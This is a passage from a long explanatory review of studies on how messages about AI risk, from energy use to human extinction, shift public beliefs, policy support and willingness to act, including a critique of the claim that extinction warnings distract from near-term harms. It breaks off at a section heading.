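The worrying text also affected views of AI that were unrelated to energy. Readers became about 10 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity. They still expected to use chatbots more over the next six months, but by a smaller margin than the control group. The hopeful text did not make people more hopeful about AI's effect on humanity or more inclined to use chatbots, but it did make them more interested in AI-run thermostats and fridges. These results were almost the same whether the information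 came from a scientist or the news.

People who read any of the four texts felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Reading one fact about Ireland's electricity apparently reminded them how little they knew. By contrast, Bernauer and McGrath's short texts on climate change had almost no effect. Opinions about AI seem to have been less settled than opinions about climate change, which is one reason a short text could change them.

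### An evening on extinction at Harvard

None of these texts sets out the doom narrative at length, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an audience that had just heard it for about an hour. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

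Attendees answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. In one, they estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoints, so the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. When many people are close to a boundary, a few of them crossing it can move the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

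People who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row depends on two people. The rest of the table fits what framing theory predicts, because an argument can add to someone's thinking only if it is new to them. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. This was the only question about priorities, and no question covered particular laws.

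The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effects of sitting in a sympathetic room or guessing what the organizers hoped to find. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if increases and decreases were equally common. This is strong evidence against random wavering, but politeness could have produced the same pattern. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of its weaknesses.

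The audience was also unusual, as one would expect at an evening talk with that title. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, although that question did not ask researchers to assume that companies would go unimpeded. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about global priority, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates of extinction risk. It doesn't show how a random sample of voters would respond, which advocacy groups have tried to find out using short messages.

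### How large the effects are

The experiments used different scales, so their results are hard to compare directly. One common solution is to divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. These conversions from the published figures are approximate:

| Experiment and outcome | Hopeful message | Worrying message |
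|---|---|---|
| Georgia State: benefits outweigh risks | +0.14 | −0.38 |
| Georgia State: importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.12 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI is good for the environment | +0.36 | −0.49 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: stricter rules for AI companies | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| Battiston and colleagues: policymakers should intervene | −0.05 | +0.14 |

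Worrying messages increased support for government action by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations in all three experiments, although the messages covered different topics and the researchers worked separately. The effects on beliefs were roughly three to four times larger.

In the expectancy-value model, a changed belief moves an attitude only in proportion to that belief's weight, which would explain the gap. If the environment makes up a fifth of what someone considers when she judges rules for AI companies, a change of 0.5 in her view of AI's environmental effects would move her view of the rules by only 0.1, about what Brodeur and colleagues found. She may also doubt that regulators would do a good job, and a text about electricity would not address that doubt. Many people wanted regulation before they read anything, which leaves fewer people to persuade.

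Worrying messages usually changed support more than hopeful ones, as people tend to give more weight to losses than to gains. But nobody checked that the messages were equally strong, and comparing AI's electricity use with a whole country's is more vivid than an 8% saving by 2050. The balanced speech offers a partial check, because it put both cases in one text. If people had given both cases equal weight, its effect should have been about +2 points, midway between the optimistic effect (−2.6) and the pessimistic one (+6.7). It was +4.0, so the pessimistic half seems to have counted for more.

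Effects of this size are typical of political communication. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing across many subjects. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when people heard competing frames, and negligible effects on behavior. In the AI experiments, only the effects on beliefs came close to medium. The petition results fit the same pattern. The speeches changed intentions to sign by at most 3 or 4 points and had no detectable effect on actual signatures. The effects would probably be smaller outside a survey, where people don't have to pass a quiz on a politician's speech and rivals are usually ready to reply.

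### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. By then the four groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or their support for any of the nine policies. Because the sample was smaller, the follow-up would probably have missed an effect of about 2 points, a third of the pessimistic speech's original effect. An effect close to the original 6.7 points is unlikely to have persisted.

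Participants seemed more interested in AI than the disappearance of the effect would suggest. About 40% of those who returned for the second survey had read at least one article or post on AI or automation since the first, and half said they had become more active on the issue or planned to, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. But the study had no comparison group of people who had not taken the first survey, and people who agree to a second survey on AI are likely to be interested in it.

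Brodeur and colleagues, the Georgia State researchers, and Kestin and Soares did not test how long their effects lasted. Research on other issues suggests that a week is a reasonable guess for a single message. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. Two of their three experiments were about breaking up large technology companies. Party cues may fade at a similar rate. In an American experiment on five policy issues, about half their influence remained after three days.

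Repeating a message helps for a while. In the five-wave study *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people received either one message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week later, 32% of the effect survived among people who had received one message and 83% among those who had received three. The extra messages did not make the effect any stronger at its peak. After eight weeks the advantage had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people in either group remained persuaded.

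The effects of some messages last much longer, perhaps because of their content. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) proposed that a message's effect should fade quickly if it only reminds people of a familiar consideration, but should last if it teaches them something new. In an older experiment that Coppock cites, support for regulating hog farms was 24 points higher among people who read a news story in favor of regulation than among those who read a story against it. Three weeks later, the gap was still 25 points. Most of those readers had probably thought little about hog farms before, so the stories may have taught them something new.

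By this reasoning, the effect of a speech about AI and jobs should fade quickly, because most participants already expected job losses. An explanation of how an AI might escape human control could have a longer effect on people who have never heard one, such as the newcomers at Harvard, but nobody surveyed them again a month later. The effect of hearing the same narrative for years is even harder to measure. Baum and colleagues concluded that an experiment able to detect the accumulated effect of repeated exposure to partisan media would need an unrealistic number of participants.

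## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from near-term harms?

The experiments on speeches and articles measured whether a message about AI changes what people think of it. Critics of the doom narrative also raise the distraction hypothesis, which holds that a warning about extinction can do harm even when people believe it, because it takes concern, news coverage and political effort away from the damage AI is already doing.

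### The argument and its critics

In June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), quotes them comparing talk of doom to "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also objected that a small group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

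In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender urge policymakers to focus on existing harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example is the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender considered toothless. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender making the same argument to the BBC, that companies direct attention elsewhere while environmental destruction and labor exploitation continue.

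The argument that extinction warnings distract from near-term harms is mostly about officials and companies. Regulators have limited time, and legislatures can pass only so many bills. If extinction risk takes up some of that time and legislation, companies may escape binding rules on wages or policing, even if voters care about those problems as much as before.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation, companies steer debate toward future risks, and politicians write bills about future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would hurt work on present harms.

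Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy on tobacco and energy too, usually by playing risks down. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. Their evidence is a handful of examples, which can't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had warned of extinction.

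Price replied to the Nature editors with a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species. Even at that rate, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800. So anyone who dismisses extinction must be almost certain it won't happen, but even a small probability is enough to justify studying it. Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be that certain when leading scientists such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them.

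His rule explains why extinction deserves some attention, but not whether that draws attention away from near-term harms. He does argue that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is negligible, as Hanna and Bender think, regulators waste any time they spend on it. If it is near the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, it deserves some of their time and is not a distraction. But whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another is a factual question, which psychologists were studying long before ChatGPT.

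### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry". On this view, worry uses up emotional resources, so people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Researchers used the idea to explain why concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. COVID-19 was later a much harder test of the idea, because a frightening new threat arrived almost everywhere within weeks.

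| Study | Attention to climate change | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues, United Kingdom | Fell from 0.145% of tweets to 0.064% | Almost unchanged |
| Sisco and colleagues, United States, Italy and China | Fell as attention to COVID-19 rose | Did not fall |
| Spisak and colleagues, United States | Fell from 0.25% of Facebook links to 0.05% | Not measured |

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. They measured how serious people thought climate change was in four ways. Three of the measures did not change significantly, and the fourth, the seriousness of climate change for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55% named climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future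 and 33% named COVID-19. However, climate strikes and Australian wildfires also happened between the two surveys and may have kept concern up.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-authored, similarly found good evidence of a finite pool of attention but little evidence of a finite pool of worry. In the larger body of data described in their 2020 conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, people whose worry about COVID-19 rose tended to become more worried about climate change as well. Psychologists call this spillover of worry from one thing to others affect generalization.

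Public attention can shift quickly. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. The proportion about climate fell by 80% as the pandemic spread, then recovered briefly during the autumn 2020 wildfires.

The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and includes studies in which worry about climate fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

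The pandemic is also an imperfect model for AI, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate problems, while extinction and deepfakes are both dangers of the same technology. The Sisco team found that when Twitter users and journalists gave more attention to COVID-19, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic was visibly affecting. Warnings about extinction may similarly draw attention to other problems with AI and away from unrelated subjects.

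### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis directly. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender:

- Study 1, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, on May 21, 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
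- Study 3, on June 13, 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Each person took part in only one study, in which a computer randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started with real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

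Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this *capability* question might mix up *likelihood*, the chance of the outcome within ten years, with *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened, so they asked about each separately in Study 2. Study 3 included all three questions.

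The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass that threshold by chance even if all were false. They therefore also report adjusted p-values, which are harder to get below 0.05.

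| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
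| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The distraction hypothesis predicts that ratings of immediate harm would fall at the same time, but they fell in only one of seven comparisons and clearly rose in Study 1.

Regardless of what they read, participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be a greater loss than any amount of bias or misinformation. The ten-point scale may have been too limited to capture the difference, or participants may have found extinction too far-fetched to rate as if it had happened.

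### Why "no consistent evidence" is weaker than "no effect"

The only fall was in Study 2's ratings of impact. Its p-value was below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and hardly different from a result just below it. Study 3, which was larger, found a small rise instead.

A rough calculation from the published figures gives Study 3's estimate of +0.11 a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. A large drop is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. If the two studies count equally, their average is a fall of about 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.2, which is consistent with either no change or a modest distraction.

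Two studies of the same effect would also produce a gap this large by chance only about one time in a hundred. The studies differed in two ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement per category, while those in Study 3 rated every statement.

In Study 2, the same headlines also raised the perceived likelihood of immediate harms by 0.36, although this rise was no longer significant after adjustment. It may offset the 0.42 fall in perceived impact. Suppose someone rated both the likelihood and the impact of job losses at 6, and we measure concern by multiplying the two ratings. Her concern would barely change, from 36 to 35.5 (6.36 × 5.58).

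The experiments may also have missed a distraction effect because the headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Someone who becomes convinced that everyone will die may react differently. Participants also answered right after reading, so the experiments can't detect an effect that builds up over years of coverage.

A more basic problem with ratings is that people don't have to choose among harms. A person can give every danger a 10. Suppose she rates bias 8 and extinction 3, and the headlines raise extinction to 5. Her concern about bias has not changed, but its share of her total concern has fallen from 73% to 62%. If she had one hour or one donation to give, she would now have more reason than before to give it to preventing extinction. A question that made people divide 100 points among harms would come closer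 to measuring the shift in attention that Hanna and Bender fear.

Hoes and Gilardi's title says that the narratives do not distract from present harms, but their results section reports only a lack of consistent evidence that they do. The data support the more careful claim Hoes makes in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

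Some people who had believed that extinction warnings distract from near-term harms welcomed the study. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, called it a good opportunity to admit that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the claim was wrong about political coalitions too. Others draw a narrower conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals only, and leaves open whether the warnings affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

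### News space

Attention can mean space in the news as well as a person's concern, and news space is probably limited. In 1992 the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed that issues compete for the public agenda, so that one can rise only if others fall. The drop in climate posts during the pandemic fits that theory. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* applies a similar idea to AI. It describes a paper in which academic ethicists blame both the people who predict disaster and the reporters who invite such predictions.

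The best count so far suggests that extinction gets a small share of the coverage of AI's harms. Allaham and colleagues found that 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that described a harm from AI raised existential risks, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. The share raising existential risks was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on near-term harms, that would have displaced about one article in fourteen.

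That estimate is rough. A language model sorted the descriptions, and in a test it put about 15% of them into a plainly wrong category. An average over nearly three years also hides peaks such as May and June 2023, when the extinction statement was widely covered, and it counts a front-page interview the same as a short item on an inside page.

AI coverage has grown so much that stories about extinction may not have to displace stories about bias. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) found that about 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, while about 2% covered climate change. If AI news displaces anything, it may be news about other subjects, though Simon's figures don't show that it has.

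### Lawmakers' time and funders' money

Critics such as Hanna and Bender care most about the third kind of attention, policymakers' time and money, which experiments on headlines don't measure. Existential risk has attracted some of both. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper skeptical of the risk, lists the 2023 summit that Rishi Sunak convened in Britain, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and the California legislature's passage of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

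The British summit is the clearest case of extinction risk taking up much of a policy agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Its organizers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reasoning and compare the summit to climate conferences, which focus on global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

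Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. It supports the shift because resources are limited. Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the alarm, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

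American state legislators seem to have ignored extinction almost completely. For *Regulating AI* (2026), researchers compared the risks in state committees' reports on AI with those in academic papers on human-computer interaction and related fields:

| Risk | Academic papers | State committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Relying on AI too much | 32% | 27% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

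The researchers call these frequencies only a rough proxy for attention. Committee reports record what legislators discussed, which is not always what they later vote on. Still, a count of zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of doomsday dominated these committees' discussions.

Congress is harder to measure. *What Washington says about AGI* used language models to search for and score every member's public statements, and found few members who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks. It warns that the scoring was noisy. Newsday reported in April 2026 that the mood at a House session became "existential", but members spent their time on chatbots handling government data, pornographic deepfakes, military AI that might refuse orders, and energy use.

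Funding for work on present harms has also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Hanna's institute received $1.1 million over two years that month, more per year than its 2021 grant provided. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public, with a focus on present harms.

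Those sums are small compared with the Future of Life Institute's $600 million. But the gap is evidence of distraction only if that money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labor, and nobody has shown that it would. A donor who fears extinction may never have considered funding anything else in AI. The grants also date from only a few months after the alarm began, too early to show a slow change in what foundations want to fund.

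A narrow definition of "AI safety" could also draw attention away from near-term harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if the term covered only catastrophes caused by future systems. Research on present harms would automatically get a lower priority, and governments seeking advice on safety would leave out the people who know most about those harms. Companies could also advertise their commitment to safety while fighting rules on the products they already sell. The paper does not measure how many institutions have adopted such a definition.

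### When one worry supports the other

Some researchers expect concern about near-term harms and concern about extinction to reinforce each other. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on path dependence, the way decisions about a technology now limit the choices available later. A government that cannot make a company disclose how its hiring software works is unlikely to be able to force disclosure about a system that might escape control. Near-term rules also give regulators the staff and legal powers they would need in an emergency.

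The evidence on individuals fits this view moderately well. In the Sisco team's data, worry spread from COVID-19 to climate change, and in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Swoboda and colleagues suggest this happens because thinking about a large danger prompts people to consider the many smaller ways things could go wrong. Advocacy groups have used their own messages to test whether that extra concern leads people to act.

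Cooperation on specific rules is harder. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning training data, which reduces bias and toxic output but might do nothing about a system that pursues its own goals. Someone worried about extinction would rather see regulators put that effort into controlling the most powerful models. When an agency has money for only one of the two, one camp doesn't get the measure it wants.

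## Which messages about AI risk lead people to act?

A message can make people much more worried about AI without getting them to act. Signing a petition, writing to a representative or joining a march takes time, and one person's effort rarely decides the outcome. Even people who say they will act often don't, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petitions.

Doubt that action works probably explains part of the gap. The Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, reports in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) that 83% of people in the UK think everyone should be able to protest, but 73% think protest rarely, if ever, makes a difference.

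### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to change what people do. In an experiment published in 1965, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. Some also got a specific plan for getting vaccinated, including a map showing the campus health center. About 28% of the students with the plan got the injection, compared with 3% of those who had only read that they should.

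In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte built a model from findings like this. A person who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect her, she ignores it. If it frightens her, she asks whether anything would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether she could do it herself (self-efficacy). If both answers are yes, she acts to reduce the danger. Otherwise she deals with her fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

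Extinction from AI is as severe as a threat can be, and anyone can sign a petition about it, but the message is weak on response efficacy, the belief that the action will work. The signer has to believe that petitions influence lawmakers, that lawmakers will restrain AI companies, and that companies in other countries won't build the dangerous system instead. Asking a school to ban a chatbot requires far fewer such beliefs.

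The evidence for the model is mixed. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included advice on what to do. But appeals without advice also worked to some extent, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired. Most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or wearing a seat belt, whereas the success of political action depends on other people.

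In a Social Change Lab experiment, about 3,500 British adults read either an unrelated text or one of five short arguments for protest rights. Three of the arguments made people more willing to act, but only one led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. That argument, which was about protest being effective and included examples of victories, raised the share who clicked by 2 percentage points. Texts about rights under threat or unfair punishment did no better than the unrelated text.

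Believing that an action works may not be enough to make people take it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Stressing how much an action would help the climate reliably made people think it helped more. But interventions that got people to think about the future were the most effective at motivating a broad range of actions, including driving less, donating and volunteering. In the 63-country climate tournament, alarming facts had no effect on belief or policy support, as its researchers wrote in Scientific American.

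Some climate campaigners now combine alarm with hope and discussion. *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), by the British climate research center CAST, evaluates local screenings of a 50-minute film, usually followed by a discussion. Of the people surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. People who stayed for two hours were probably more motivated to begin with, so the discussion may have caused only part of the difference. Each extra screening in a constituency was also associated with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call in a given week, but places with many screenings probably had more activists who were already lobbying their MPs.

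### Ranking messages against each other

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation.

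Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their mortality defend their existing worldview. That theory is in some doubt because a 2022 replication project involving 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic results.

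Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could make remote dangers other than AI risk feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, they had people write a story about their own lives with an AI's help. In one experiment the story was about a cyberattack on satellites, and in another it was about waiting 14 months for a doctor because of cuts to science funding. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, so making a danger feel close seems easier than changing what people want done about it.

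Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to compare 18 messages about AI. They wrote three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

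MaxDiff gets a lot of information from two clicks. Suppose someone sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. She has ranked jobs above the other three and extinction below the other three. There are six possible pairs, and only her preference between children and weapons remains unknown. A simple way to score the answers is to subtract the "least" choices from the "most" choices and divide by the number of times a message appeared. These numbers are invented:

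| Message | Times shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 100 | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 100 | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 100 | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

In the real survey, messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also performed more consistently than those on any other theme. Weapons did modestly well. People chose inequality, mental health and existential risk more often as least compelling than as most compelling, and existential risk came last. Mental health would have scored about zero without one badly received message about an AI therapist.

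Preferences differed by age and politics:

- People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to children and jobs.
- Those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality.
- Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst across all demographics, which overstates that last result.

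MaxDiff cannot show that a message changes anyone's mind or behavior. The scores in the example always add up to zero because every "most" choice comes with a "least" choice. The table could look the same whether all four messages doubled the number of people who signed a petition or none had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that read nothing, and they did not count signatures or calls to representatives. They describe the test as showing which messages would make people act, but people chose the message they found compelling. That may be the one they already agreed with, in which case it could change them the least.

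Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the first-place result. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### The British experiment

A randomized trial with a real petition can answer some questions that MaxDiff can't. Social Change Lab planned to run one because, according to its director in the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, almost no research existed on getting people to act on AI. The lab would tell different groups about different harms, then measure what people intended to do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

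The main published account of the results is *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder who argues that AI safety campaigners should lead with other harms. According to the post, the Lab's preregistered trial in March 2026 included 3,467 British adults and scored each harm on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
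| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Relationship harms | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post doesn't explain how the Lab built the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab rescaled the results so that the strongest harm got 100. Suppose reading about environmental harms had raised willingness to act by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and reading about extinction by 0.07. Rescaling them this way would give 100 and 14. Increases of 0.05 and 0.007 would give the same scores, although nobody would notice effects that small. So the index supports a ranking, but it does not mean that seven times as many people would act on environmental harms as on extinction.

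The post adds that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. The rate may be higher because the Lab made signing easier. The post does not give the rate for each harm or for people who read about none, so the figure can't show that any message caused people to sign. If the trial kept the eight groups planned in the proposal, each had about 430 people, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

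Other details in the post call for some caution. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction leaves no hero or victim to root for, but the third barrier in their paper is the lack of personal connection. It also cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the foundation's survey among others, describe concern as steady at around 60%. Neither discrepancy shows that the index scores are wrong.

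The figures illustrate the gap between concern and action. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 60% of people worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, yet relationship harms scored well below job loss on the Lab's index. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report that the Lab found AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and conclude from this that warfare is the most likely cause of protest. If the Lab's index is right, that conclusion doesn't follow, because environmental harms ranked first on willingness to act.

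According to the forum post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the Lab's trial. People were also more willing to act when a harm was already happening and when it affected others they cared about. These are associations, and people who are already activists may simply get angrier.

A study by Stefan Leach and colleagues, described in Neuroscience News, examined 1.2 million posts on X that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions. Posts expressing moral outrage spread further, but among posts that spread equally far, those expressing outrage were associated with fewer signatures. Language about shared identity, helping others and people's power to change things was associated with more signatures but not more sharing. As in the climate tournament, sharing was a poor guide to actions that take more effort.

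### Moving from present harms to future ones

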